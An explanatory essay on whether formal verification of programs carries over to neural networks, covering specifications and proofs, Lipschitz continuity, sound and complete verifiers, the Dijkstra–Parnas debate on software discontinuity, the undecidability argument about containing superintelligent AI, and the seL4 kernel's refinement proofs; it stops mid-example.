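# Can formal verification of programs be extended to neural networks?

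## What a proof about a program says, and what a neural network is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification on every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do, or must never do. Formal verification was first developed for ordinary computer programs. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace its first systematic form to the late 1960s and describe how aircraft makers now use it on flight software, where one tool checks programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. A neural network is also a program, because a computer runs it by carrying out a fixed list of arithmetic operations on its input. But a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's parameters, adjusting them until the network does well on examples. This raises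 the question of whether anyone can prove things about a program produced this way.

An old argument for doubting even ordinary programs is that, unlike physical things, they are not continuous, so the smallest change to a program's text can change everything it does. The question is worth taking up now because proofs take much less work than they used to. The team that verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proving as on designing and writing the code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites that figure and reports that several language models can prove comparably strong statements about a small piece of decompression software in about 20 minutes. The proofs were in Lean, a programming language in which one can also state theorems and have a computer check them. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI has also translated all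 of zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean, passed the library's tests and proved the translation correct.

### Specification, proof and test

Take one line of code, which computes the midpoint of two whole numbers:

`mid = (low + high) / 2`

The division discards any remainder. The line comes from binary search, the standard way of finding an entry in a sorted list by halving, again and again, the stretch in which the entry may lie. For the search to work, `mid` has to fall between `low` and `high`. In the notation that Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses for programs and networks alike, the specification is

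{ 0 ≤ low ≤ high } mid ← (low + high) / 2 { low ≤ mid ≤ high }

The first bracket holds the precondition, which limits the inputs. The last holds the postcondition, which the output must satisfy whenever the input satisfies the precondition.

The proof starts from the precondition that low ≤ high. The sum low + high is then at least 2 × low and at most 2 × high, so half of it lies between low and high. Discarding the remainder can lower that half by ½, but not below low, because low is a whole number. This argument covers all of the infinitely many pairs that meet the precondition. Without the precondition, the specification would also allow the pair low = 9, high = 1, which gives mid = 5 and fails the postcondition because 5 is less than 9. An input that the specification allows but that fails the postcondition is called a counterexample.

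A test, by contrast, runs the program on one input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, each took some tens of microseconds, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testers therefore try only a sample of inputs, which can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none. Dijkstra proposed that we stop treating the mechanism as a black box and reason from its internal structure, as the midpoint proof does. In the decompression example, the published standard gives three sample outputs for a function that builds a decoding table, while the theorem covers every table the function can produce. Part of the theorem is that, for each symbol that occurs and each target state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads to that target.

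Loops make such reasoning harder, because the number of steps depends on the input. The proof usually relies on a relation that every pass through the loop preserves. Dijkstra gives a program that finds the remainder of a divided by d. It starts with r = a and doubles a copy of d until the copy exceeds r. It then halves the copy repeatedly until it equals d again, and after each halving subtracts the copy from r if it is no larger than r. Every pass through the halving loop keeps r at least 0 and smaller than the copy, and r always leaves the same remainder as a on division by d. When the copy equals d again, r must therefore be the remainder of a divided by d.

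### A network as a program

Neural networks have no loops of this kind. Albarghouthi treats them as programs in which each operation happens once, in a fixed order. (Some networks for text repeat operations, but the length of the input fixes the number of repetitions, so one can write them out in full.) A standard network alternates two operations. It computes weighted sums of its current numbers, adding a constant to each. It then applies the function relu(x) = max(0, x) to each sum, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer thus turns a list of numbers z into relu(Wz + b), though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. In this report, the network's weights are the entries of W and the added constants in b.

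A network small enough to check by hand is

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x from −1 to 2.

It has one input, two ReLUs in the middle, and an output that adds them with weights 1 and −1. If x is at most 0, both ReLUs return zero and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first is active and f(x) = x. From 1 upwards both are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. So the maximum is exactly 1, and those three cases amount to a proof of

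{ −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 } r ← f(x) { r ≤ 1 }

In principle, this is no different from the midpoint proof. Running the network takes a single input to a single output. *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021), a set of lecture slides from the Stony Brook AI Institute, describes verification as taking a whole set of inputs to the set of outputs that can result. A network is also not a black box in Dijkstra's sense, since anyone who has the file can read every weight. The difficulty is that the weights in a trained network, unlike the 1 and −1 above, were not chosen by someone with a proof in mind.

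### Three kinds of small change

People who argue about whether small changes have large effects in software often mean different kinds of change, and a claim that is true of one kind may be false of another.

Changing the plus sign in the midpoint line to a minus sign makes the program return −5 for the pair 10 and 20, instead of 15. The counterpart in a network is a change to the weights. Suppose the final weight in f changes from −1 to −0.9. The output at x = 2 rises from 1 to 1.1, and it moves by at most 0.1 anywhere in the range. But the postcondition r ≤ 1 is now false, so the old proof no longer applies. A change of weights can therefore invalidate a proof even when it barely changes the network's behaviour.

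One can change the program's input without changing the program. Running f on 0.6 instead of 0.5 changes its output from 0.5 to 0.6. Most work on verifying networks concerns input changes, particularly local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given input.

One can also change the training data and train again. Training proceeds in many small steps, each of which takes a batch of examples and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on them. Altering an example therefore changes one step and the starting point of every later step. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) treat the whole procedure as a function from data to weights and bound the weights it can return. They keep an interval for each weight. At every step, they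 bound how far the weights could move, given all permitted alterations to the batch and all weights within the current intervals, and extend the intervals to match. The final intervals contain the weights of every network that the altered data could have produced, but they may be much wider than necessary.

A disturbance in the middle of training belongs with this last case, though it looks like a change of weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network partway, copied it, disturbed one copy and trained both to the end with every source of randomness held identical. Early in training, disturbing a single weight reliably sent the copies to different solutions, in the sense that networks with weights partway between those of the two copies had a higher error than either. The same disturbance later in training did not. "Changing one weight slightly"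 can therefore mean two quite different experiments, depending on whether more training follows.

### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) makes the idea of a harmless small change exact by applying the definition of continuity from mathematical analysis to programs. A program is continuous at an input if a small enough change to the input changes the output as little as one likes: for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that changing the input by less than δ changes the output by less than ε. Continuity doesn't limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. A Lipschitz constant is such a limit, a number K such that changing the input by d changes the output by at most K × d. Sorting a list of numbers has K = 1, because if no entry moves by more than d, no entry of the sorted list does either.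 The exponential function eˣ is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant, since its slope grows without limit. The steepest slope of f is 1, so f has K = 1.

Both definitions, as Chaudhuri and colleagues state them, concern changes to the input. They extend easily to weights, because weights are numbers and the output of a ReLU network, which is built from sums, products and ReLUs, varies continuously with them. They are harder to extend to program text, because there is no agreed distance between two texts, and without one "a small enough change to the text" has no definite meaning. Every program whose inputs are whole numbers is trivially continuous, since the only change smaller than 1 is no change at all. A classifier can be discontinuous even if the rest of the network is continuous, because it outputs the label with the highest score, and that label jumps where two scores tie.

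A Lipschitz constant can turn a finite set of tests into a proof. At the seven points −1, −0.5, 0 and so on up to 2, the largest value of f is 1. Every other input lies within 0.25 of a tested one, and K = 1, so the seven tests prove that f never exceeds 1.25 in the range. This method scales badly, though. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and testing every combination of seven values per pixel would take 7⁷⁸⁴ tests.

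### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions automatically. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. The seven-point method is sound, provided K is right. It is not complete, because with a finer grid it can prove f ≤ 1.01 or f ≤ 1.001, but it can never prove f ≤ 1, which is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none will never reject a true property. Such a search is unsound, because it will also accept false properties.

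Soundness is the one property that verification cannot do without, and even mature tools can lose it. In July 2026, a release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug in its proof checker. A malicious program could use the bug to make the checker accept a proof of any statement, true or false.

Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it meets its specification. Urban and Miné conclude that a sound tool must give up full automation, completeness, or coverage of all programs. ReLU networks are easier in this respect. Albarghouthi shows how to translate one into a formula made of linear inequalities, whose size grows only in proportion to the network, and an algorithm can always decide formulas of that kind. A sound, complete and automatic verifier for ReLU networks is therefore possible in theory, at least for properties that can also be expressed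 as linear inequalities. But the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with the size of the network in the worst case.

### What a proof leaves open

The midpoint line is wrong even though it has a proof. Jon Bentley proved and tested a binary search containing it in a well-known 1986 textbook. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) describes how he wrote the same line into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Java's ordinary integers stop at 2³¹ − 1. If low and high are both 2³⁰, their sum should be 2³¹, but it wraps around to −2³¹, which makes the midpoint negative. The proof assumed integers of unlimited size, but the program used integers with a fixed range. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` fixes the error because no intermediate result then exceeds high.

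Dijkstra had already dealt with this kind of problem sensibly, by stating as assumptions whatever the proof needs from the machine. His remainder program needs only exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 to 2a. Proofs about networks need the same care because they are usually about real numbers, while the computer works in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Szász and colleagues give an example in which the result depends on the order of the terms. In the common double-precision format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. Different hardware may add the same terms in different orders. A proof about the real-number network therefore may not hold for the network that actually runs.

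A proof also assumes that the specification is the right one. The main theorem about the Lean version of zlib is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone doesn't rule out a "compressor" that returns its input unchanged. In To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent attacked the verified code. In 105 million test runs it found no memory errors in that code, but it did find two bugs just outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no specification. The other, again an addition that wrapped round, was in the software that runs every Lean program.

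People train a network to recognise cats because they cannot define mathematically what a picture of a cat is. Albarghouthi therefore regards a proof of full correctness as unrealistic and turns to partial properties such as robustness. He is also among those who think specification is harder than verification. Robustness illustrates the difficulty, because a network that answers "cat" to every picture is locally robust around every input, at any distance, and a sound verifier could correctly certify it as robust.

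## The argument that programs, unlike physical things, are not continuous

Dijkstra objected to testing the 27-bit multiplier because it has too many inputs to try. Nearly twenty years later, in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he gave a deeper reason for distrusting samples. He argued that people misjudge programs because they learned what to expect from quite different mechanisms.

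### The hammer and the single bit

Most familiar mechanisms respond gradually. Pressing a pencil a little harder draws a slightly thicker line, and a violinist whose finger is slightly out of place plays slightly out of tune. Over a large range, the behaviour of such a mechanism is a continuous function of everything one can adjust. Often it is also monotonic, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the adjustment grows. This is why a person who needs a hammer for nails of various sizes tests it on the smallest and the largest and, if it drives both, trusts it with the sizes in between.

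A program is digital, so the smallest possible change to it is flipping a single bit, and that can drastically change what the program does. On ordinary PC processors, for example, the machine instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ in one bit. Flipping that bit in a password check can make the program reject the right password and accept any wrong one.

Dijkstra concluded that computing has "no meaningful metric" and never will, meaning no useful measure of distance under which small changes have small effects. The word "meaningful" matters because some metrics meet this condition without being useful. For example, if the distance between two programs is defined as the largest difference between their outputs, small changes have small effects by definition. But nobody can tell that distance from the text of the two programs, so it doesn't help a programmer who wants to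 know whether an edit is safe.

The comparison with the hammer is inexact because the nail is an input, whereas the bit is part of the program. Changing a bit would be more like making the hammer slightly heavier. Dijkstra attributed the same fragility to all digital information, which would include inputs, but he gave no example of an input.

Monotonicity, rather than continuity, also justifies trusting the hammer. If the hammer's performance only rises or only falls with the size of the nail, then its performance on any nail between two tested sizes lies between the two results. Continuity alone does not guarantee this. The function relu(1 − 1000 × |x − 0.5|) is continuous, and it is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1. It is also zero in between, except within 0.001 of 0.5, where it rises to 1 and falls back. A tester who tried a hundred random points between 0 and 1 would miss this spike about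 four times in five.

### Parnas on hidden surprises

The software engineer David Parnas had made the case about inputs three years earlier, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). It collects eight essays he submitted when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He wrote that a system of continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. As the spike shows, continuity does not guarantee this. The property he describes is closer to having a small Lipschitz constant.

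Engineers built discrete devices long before computers, and Parnas explained how they handled them. If a device had few states, they tested them all. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but it consists of many copies of small circuits, and manufacturers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Other devices combine discrete and continuous behaviour, such as a circuit with a few diodes, each of which either conducts or blocks. For such a circuit, engineers list the combinations of conducting and blocking diodes and apply continuous mathematics within each. These methods don't work for software, because a program with ten 32-bit variables has 2³²⁰ possible states, there is little repetition to exploit, and the functions that describe the program's behaviour are, according to Parnas, not continuous.

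A ReLU network resembles the circuit with diodes. Once we know which ReLUs pass their input on and which block it, the rest of the calculation is only weighted sums. The three cases in the previous section's proof about f were combinations of this kind. The method suits circuits because they usually have few combinations to check, but a network with n ReLUs may have up to 2ⁿ.

### A reason for proof, or a reason against it?

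If similar inputs can lead to quite different behaviour, a tester cannot interpolate between samples to learn how a program behaves on untested inputs. Dijkstra took this as a reason to prove programs correct, because a proof can cover every input. He illustrated the point with the problem of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. They cannot, and the proof is much shorter than trying every placement. Each domino covers one white square and one black, but the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. The same argument applies to any rectangular board whose sides are even.

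Dijkstra wanted programmers to ignore a program's individual runs and reason from the text that defines them all. Such reasoning doesn't require similar runs to end similarly. On his view, then, discontinuity means that programmers can't gain confidence in a program by testing a sample of its runs, but they can still prove it correct.

Parnas agreed that logic can deal with discontinuous functions, but he doubted that anyone could use it on real software, for serious reasons unrelated to continuity. In his essay on verification, he reported that the programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long. Long proofs that only their author has read tend to contain errors. Nobody had a trustworthy specification for missile defence, and there were no techniques for proving what a program would do while an enemy was destroying the hardware.

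Denning (1989) printed Dijkstra's talk in *Teaching Computing Science* with responses from seven colleagues, several of whom thought the hard part of programming is finding out what the program should do. Richard Karp, who works on algorithms, quoted a colleague who considered large programs inherently unspecifiable. Dijkstra answered that a specification acts as a firewall between two problems. The first is whether a program that met the specification would be the one we want, which takes psychology and experiment to settle. The second is whether the program does meet the specification, which is a matter for proof.

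In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued directly from discontinuity to the failure of proof. They were attacking the hope that researchers could start by verifying small algorithms and then, because large systems consist of small algorithms, prove a large system correct by adding up many small proofs. They replied that real systems consist largely of patches, user interfaces and error messages, and that "altering a line or sometimes even a bit" can wreck a program in ways that nobody can predict. They wrote that discontinuity "sounds the death knell for verification". They saw no reason to believe that a big proof can be the sum of small ones, that proving a modified program is any easier than proving the original, or that a proof can carry over to a program that differs by a single line.

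None of this follows from discontinuity alone. It also requires that the proof about each part of a program depend on the full text of all the other parts, so that any edit could upset any step. Binary search shows how a proof can avoid such dependence. The proof that the search works relies on only one fact about the line that computes the midpoint, its contract: given low ≤ high, it returns a whole number from low to high. A programmer who replaces the line with `low + (high - low) / 2` has to prove that the new line meets the contract and can keep the rest of the proof. Even `mid = low` meets the contract. The search then checks the entries one by one and runs far more slowly, but it still finds whatever is in the list. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign breaks the contract, and anyone who tries to redo the proof will find the problem at that line.

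So discontinuity limits proof only where the parts of a system have no contracts much simpler than the parts themselves. De Millo and colleagues thought this was normal for real software. They described specifications as long as the systems they specify, which change daily or hourly, and cited the French national railway, whose payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Their claim is empirical, and the seL4 kernel, whose developers must update its proof as the code changes, is a better test of it than any argument about bits.

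De Millo and colleagues argued mainly that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because others read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use it, and that nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social activity but denied that formal verification is at odds with it. De Millo and colleagues' paper still divides people. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reported that it was to appear in a collection of classic papers, and that a colleague of the collection's editor had accused it of overreach. It clearly did overreach in predicting that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. The machine-checked proof of the Lean version of zlib is a counterexample, and nobody had to read that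 proof line by line because a program checked it.

### How often a small change matters

Dijkstra's premise is only that a one-bit change can be drastic, which a single example is enough to establish. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) tried to measure how often small changes are drastic, using a method borrowed from biology. They randomly mutated 22 programs, including sorting routines, the compression tool bzip2 and the text-search tool grep. Each mutation deleted a statement, copied one to another place or swapped two. They mutated both the source code and the assembly code, the machine-level instructions that a compiler produces. They changed only statements that the programs' tests ran, because changes elsewhere could not have affected the tests. If several mutants compiled to the same optimised code, they counted them once.

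On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed all the tests, and for no program was the figure below 21.2%. Harrand, Allier and colleagues (2019), in *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants*, repeated the experiment with a different tool on six Java libraries. Between 15.7% and about 30% of the variants that compiled passed the tests. (Schulte and colleagues also counted variants that failed to compile, so on their measure the Java figures would be lower.)

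The obvious objection is that poor tests let faulty mutants pass. Schulte and colleagues took this seriously, and their figures show how much the quality of the tests could matter. About a quarter of the mutants of bubble sort, a simple sorting program, passed its proper tests, but 84.8% passed when the only requirement was to compile and run without crashing.

There are two good reasons to think that weak tests are not the whole explanation. Four small sorting programs still averaged 26.7%, even though their tests exercised every instruction. The researchers also examined 35 surviving mutants of bubble sort by hand and judged every one to be a correct sorting program. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did some redundant work. Weak tests probably do account for part of the overall figure, since the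 average was higher, at 43.7%, for the ordinary software projects, whose tests were patchier.

Another of their experiments gives the objection more support than they acknowledged. They planted five faults in each of 11 programs, wrote a test for each fault, and withheld those tests while they generated 5,000 surviving mutants of each program. In eight of the programs, at least one mutant passed a withheld test, and so no longer had that fault. Schulte and colleagues presented this as a way to repair unknown bugs, and it may be one. But it also means that two programs with identical test results behaved differently on an input that the tests had left out. The share of mutants that compute exactly the same function as the original is much smaller, between 6% and 10% in counts that Schulte and colleagues collected from four older papers, which used other kinds of mutation.

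Software is evidently less brittle than its reputation suggests, and De Millo and colleagues had already remarked that fairly substantial changes sometimes seem to alter nothing. But this does little to support interpolation. If a third of all edits are harmless but nobody can tell which ones from their size, a programmer still has to check every edit. Interpolation requires a measure of nearness that predicts the effect of a change, like the one the buyer of the hammer relies on, and a survival rate does not provide it. The correct mutants of bubble sort are better evidence about proof. They show that many different texts can meet the same specification, which is why a proof that uses only the specification of a part can still hold when the part's text changes.

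### Continuity in the inputs

Parnas's claim is false as a general statement about inputs. Chaudhuri and colleagues quoted it and answered with a list of standard algorithms that are continuous, many of them with a Lipschitz constant. The simplest is sorting, which has a constant of 1. Another is finding the length of the shortest route through a road network. If there are N roads and none of them changes in length by more than d, the shortest length changes by at most N × d, because a shortest route uses each road at most once. The route itself, however, can change completely after a small change in road lengths. Suppose the best route is 10 km long and the next best, which shares no road with it, is 10.1 km. Adding 0.2 km to a road on the best route raises the shortest length by only 0.1 km, but the 10.1 km route is now the shortest.

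Some problems are continuous in one input and not in another. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total cost stays within a budget. If there are N items and the value of each changes by at most d, the best total value changes by at most N × d. But the best total value is discontinuous in the budget. With a single item that costs 5 and is worth 100, it is 100 for a budget of 5 and 0 for a budget of 4.999.

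Programs for all these problems contain if-statements, which are the usual source of jumps because a tiny change in the input can make the program take the other branch. Chaudhuri and colleagues devised a mostly automatic method for proving that no jump occurs. For a statement of the form "if B then P1 else P2", the method first proves that P1 and P2 are each continuous. It then finds the boundary of B, the states where an arbitrarily small change can switch B between true and false. Finally, a theorem prover checks that P1 and P2 produce the same outputs everywhere on that boundary.

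A program for the absolute value returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. At the boundary, x = 0, both branches return 0. Bubble sort repeatedly compares two neighbouring entries and swaps them if the left one is larger. At the boundary the two entries are equal, so swapping them changes nothing. A knapsack program that takes an item if it fits the budget fails the check that both branches give the same result at the boundary, because one branch takes the item and the other leaves it.

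Even if every pass of a loop is continuous, a tiny change in the input may make the loop run once more or once less. The method therefore requires that, in any state where this could happen, another pass would leave the relevant variables unchanged. The method is sound but not complete, and it treats numbers as exact reals. Chaudhuri and colleagues demonstrated it on programs including Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. They granted that whole software systems are rarely continuous, and aimed to find the parts that are.

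These results concern a program's inputs, so they do not affect Dijkstra's point about its text. Reversing the comparison in bubble sort makes the program sort from largest to smallest. The program still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it now gives the wrong answer for almost every list.

In *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions* (1991), De Millo and Lipton, two of the critics of 1979, treated programs as rules that take a machine from one discrete state to the next. They proved that for every such rule there is a smooth function on the real numbers that agrees with it on all legal states and has exactly the same complexity. They suggested that nothing in principle prevents software engineers from using classical analysis. The result is less surprising than it sounds, since one can always draw a smooth curve through a set of separate points. But the curve may be extremely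 steep between those points, and then its smoothness doesn't help a tester.

A referee objected that software is discontinuous in another respect, because small changes to code result in large changes in behaviour. De Millo and Lipton replied that this notion is vague. Foo (1993), in *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, suggested replacing it with a more natural measure that captures a similar intuition. The criticism is fair because there is no agreed measure of distance between texts, and it also applies to the "death knell" of 1979, which relied on the same notion.

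### How continuous physical things are

The argument requires physical things to be continuous, but some are not. In the debate that Denning printed, Parnas himself pointed out that older technologies can also be very sensitive to minor changes. Near a resonance, a slight change in frequency can make a structure collapse or a component burn out.

Buckling is a clearer case. A ruler pressed at both ends stays straight until the force reaches a critical value, then bows sideways. In the standard theory, the bend just above that value grows as the square root of the extra force. It grows from zero, so it is continuous, but its slope at the critical force is infinite, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The direction of the bend is truly discontinuous, because imperfections too small to see determine whether the ruler bows left or right.

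Chaotic systems are continuous, but in practice this is little help in predicting them. Suppose a baker repeatedly rolls a strip of dough to twice its length and folds it in half. Each round doubles the distance between two neighbouring grains of flour, until they are far enough apart for the fold to come between them. A grain's position after n rounds is a continuous function of its starting position, with a Lipschitz constant of 2ⁿ, which is about a billion after 30 rounds. To predict the grain's position in a metre of dough to within 10 centimetres after those 30 rounds, one would have to know its starting position to within roughly the width of an atom.

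Dijkstra and Parnas both allowed for such cases. Dijkstra spoke only of continuity "over a large range", and Parnas of components within their normal operating range. Engineers keep bridges away from their resonant frequencies and load columns well below the critical force. They can do this because they know which frequencies and loads are dangerous, whereas programmers have no comparable guide to which edits are dangerous.

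William Scherlis, another participant in the debate, said that software designers deliberately seek a "coarse continuity", in which a small improvement in what a system can do requires only a small investment. He admitted that this may mean completely redesigning some component that the user doesn't see.

Dijkstra added in brackets that redundancy or error correction does not essentially change the picture. He gave no reason, but an example supports him. If a computer stores every bit three times and uses the majority value, flipping one copy has no effect, but flipping two copies of the same bit has the full effect that flipping the single bit had before, so the program's behavior can still change abruptly. Error correction also protects a program against damage in storage, not against a programmer's mistakes. If a programmer types the wrong sign, the computer stores that wrong sign correctly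 in all three copies.

However, being digital is an advantage against physical disturbances. A digital circuit treats any voltage close enough to the standard level for 1 as a 1, and passes on a 1 at full strength. Small disturbances are therefore removed at each step, whereas in an analogue computer they can add up. Without this correction, we could learn little from a proof about exact symbols about how a machine built from imperfect parts would behave.

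### The separate argument from undecidability

Another well-known argument against verification comes from the theory of computation and is easily confused with this one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, discussed it in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). That response addressed a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, which had concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI.

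The argument starts from the fact that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever does some particular unsafe thing. For any program P that does not itself do the unsafe thing, we can write a new program that first runs P and then does the unsafe thing. The new program is unsafe exactly if P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops. No procedure can do this for every such P, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's theorem, from the previous section, extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or all lack.

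The undecidability argument does not depend on small changes having large effects, so it would hold even if someone found a perfect measure of distance between programs. Conversely, undecidability does not apply to Dijkstra's multiplier, which has finitely many inputs and always finishes, yet nobody can test it exhaustively.

CSER replied that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, while an engineer needs to know about only one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also write a program so that it is easy to verify. A verifier that sometimes reaches no answer is then good enough, because they can rewrite whatever it fails to prove. The reply is convincing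 as far as it goes, though CSER added that a program can still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated some of this by assuming that a superintelligent machine might run arbitrary programs in its work, so that proving the machine safe would mean proving arbitrary programs safe. CSER answered that designers could build a machine that does not run arbitrary programs. That would be a real restriction, since AI coding agents already write and run their own programs. A milder restriction is to limit the number of steps each program may run. One can always decide whether a program does something unsafe on a given input within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

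## The seL4 kernel: dividing a program so that it can be proved

CSER replied to the undecidability argument that engineers can write a program so that it is easy to verify. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, did this on a large scale. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the machine from its faults. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 because it is a microkernel, which leaves everything that doesn't need privileged mode to ordinary programs.

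In 2009, a team in Sydney finished proving that seL4's C code does only what its specification allows, whatever the programs running on it do. De Millo and colleagues had predicted that such a proof would fail because each part of a real system depends on the code of all the others. seL4 is a fair test of that prediction because its functions depend heavily on one another and its developers have kept changing it since the proof.

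### Refinement

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does in terms of sets, lists and functions. The executable specification adds specific data structures and algorithms, and the C code implements them. The team then proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, meaning that each does only what the more abstract description allows.

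*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010), the team's short account, illustrates this with the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running piece of a program) gets the processor next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The executable specification searches queues, one for each priority, and takes the first thread from the highest-priority queue that isn't empty. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

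To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that holds between a detailed state s and an abstract state σ when they describe the same situation. They then proved, for every such pair:

if R(s, σ) and the detailed system can step from s to s′, then the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ with R(s′, σ′).

If the two systems start in matching states, they can therefore stay matched for any number of steps. R also requires everything visible from outside the kernel to be identical, so the code can never do anything visible that the specification rules out. Suppose threads A and B are ready and A has the higher priority. The detailed scheduler picks A, and the abstract one could also have picked A, so the step has a counterpart. This holds in every state only if each thread in the queues is ready to run, which the team had to prove separately.

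The benefit came later, when the team proved integrity, which means that no program can change data it has no authority to change. They proved it about the abstract specification without looking at the C code, and refinement extended the result to the code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the integrity proof took 7.4 person-months, about an eighteenth of the 11 person-years spent on the original proof. In an interview with Muehlhauser, Gerwin Klein, who led the project, put the difference in effort at a factor of 20. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of abstraction, because the two proofs are of different theorems. Klein and colleagues also estimated that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times the effort.

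Some properties, such as confidentiality, can hold for a specification but fail for an implementation that refines it. Suppose the specification allows the scheduler to pick either thread A or thread B, and an implementation picks A when some secret bit is 1 and B when it is 0. The implementation refines the specification, yet anyone who can see which thread runs learns the secret. To prove confidentiality, the team had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs to match, which took 18.5 person-months. With the confidentiality proofs themselves and a change to the scheduler, the total was 40.7 person-months, more than five times the effort of proving integrity.

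### What a contract contains

Refinement divides the proof into levels. Within each level, the team divided the proof by function, giving each function a precondition and a postcondition as its contract. As with the midpoint line in binary search, a programmer can rewrite a function h without changing the proof about a function g that calls it, provided the new h meets the old contract. If the new h guarantees less, the programmer has to recheck the proof about g. But if g still meets its own contract, the proofs about the functions that call g still hold.

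This worked as intended for small optimisations of seL4. Changes that took about a day to write took one person two or three days to verify. The largest optimisation was a fast route for short messages between programs, and its contract required it to behave exactly like the slower route it replaced. Verifying it took five person-months, mostly because the team had to extend its tools, but the proof about the kernel's design hardly changed.

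Much of the work in proving a kernel's contracts, however, is showing that no function damages data used elsewhere in the kernel. For example, the scheduler's queues can be doubly linked lists, in which each entry points to the next and the previous one, and the kernel relies on those pointers always being right. Any function that writes to memory through a pointer could damage them, even if it has nothing to do with scheduling, so every function has to guarantee that it leaves the lists intact. A property that every operation must preserve is called an invariant. The team proved about 80 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the first refinement, from the abstract specification to the executable one. The other 20% went into showing that the two descriptions correspond.

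De Millo and colleagues had this coupling in mind, and making the kernel small makes it worse because the developers had already moved out whatever they could separate. The parts that remained all depended on one another. Klein told Muehlhauser that, for this reason, the team could at first make little use of abstraction.

Heiser roughly estimates the effort modularity would have saved. Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification of size n takes about n² effort. Dividing it into k equal modules would reduce the effort to k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Ten modules would therefore take a tenth of the effort, though seL4 doesn't have ten modules. Heiser calls the estimate highly optimistic because the separate specifications would almost certainly add up to more than n.

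### Isolation, and a log file

Separation is much easier to achieve outside the kernel. seL4 controls access with capabilities, tokens that each specify an object and what the holder may do with it. A program with no capability for an object cannot touch it. If two programs share no channel, neither can influence the other, and engineers can verify each on its own. The kernel enforces this isolation while the programs run, so it holds even for hostile programs and others about which nobody has proved anything, whereas the contract between h and g holds only if someone has proved something about h.

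Klein's example is a critical device that keeps a log, which only the logging program should be able to change. In a conventional system, an engineer would have to prove that none of the other programs with access to files ever overwrites the log, or else prove that the file system's whole access-control mechanism is correct. Klein's alternative is to place a small filter between the other programs and the file system. For each request to write, it does this:

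`if target == LOG then refuse else pass it on`

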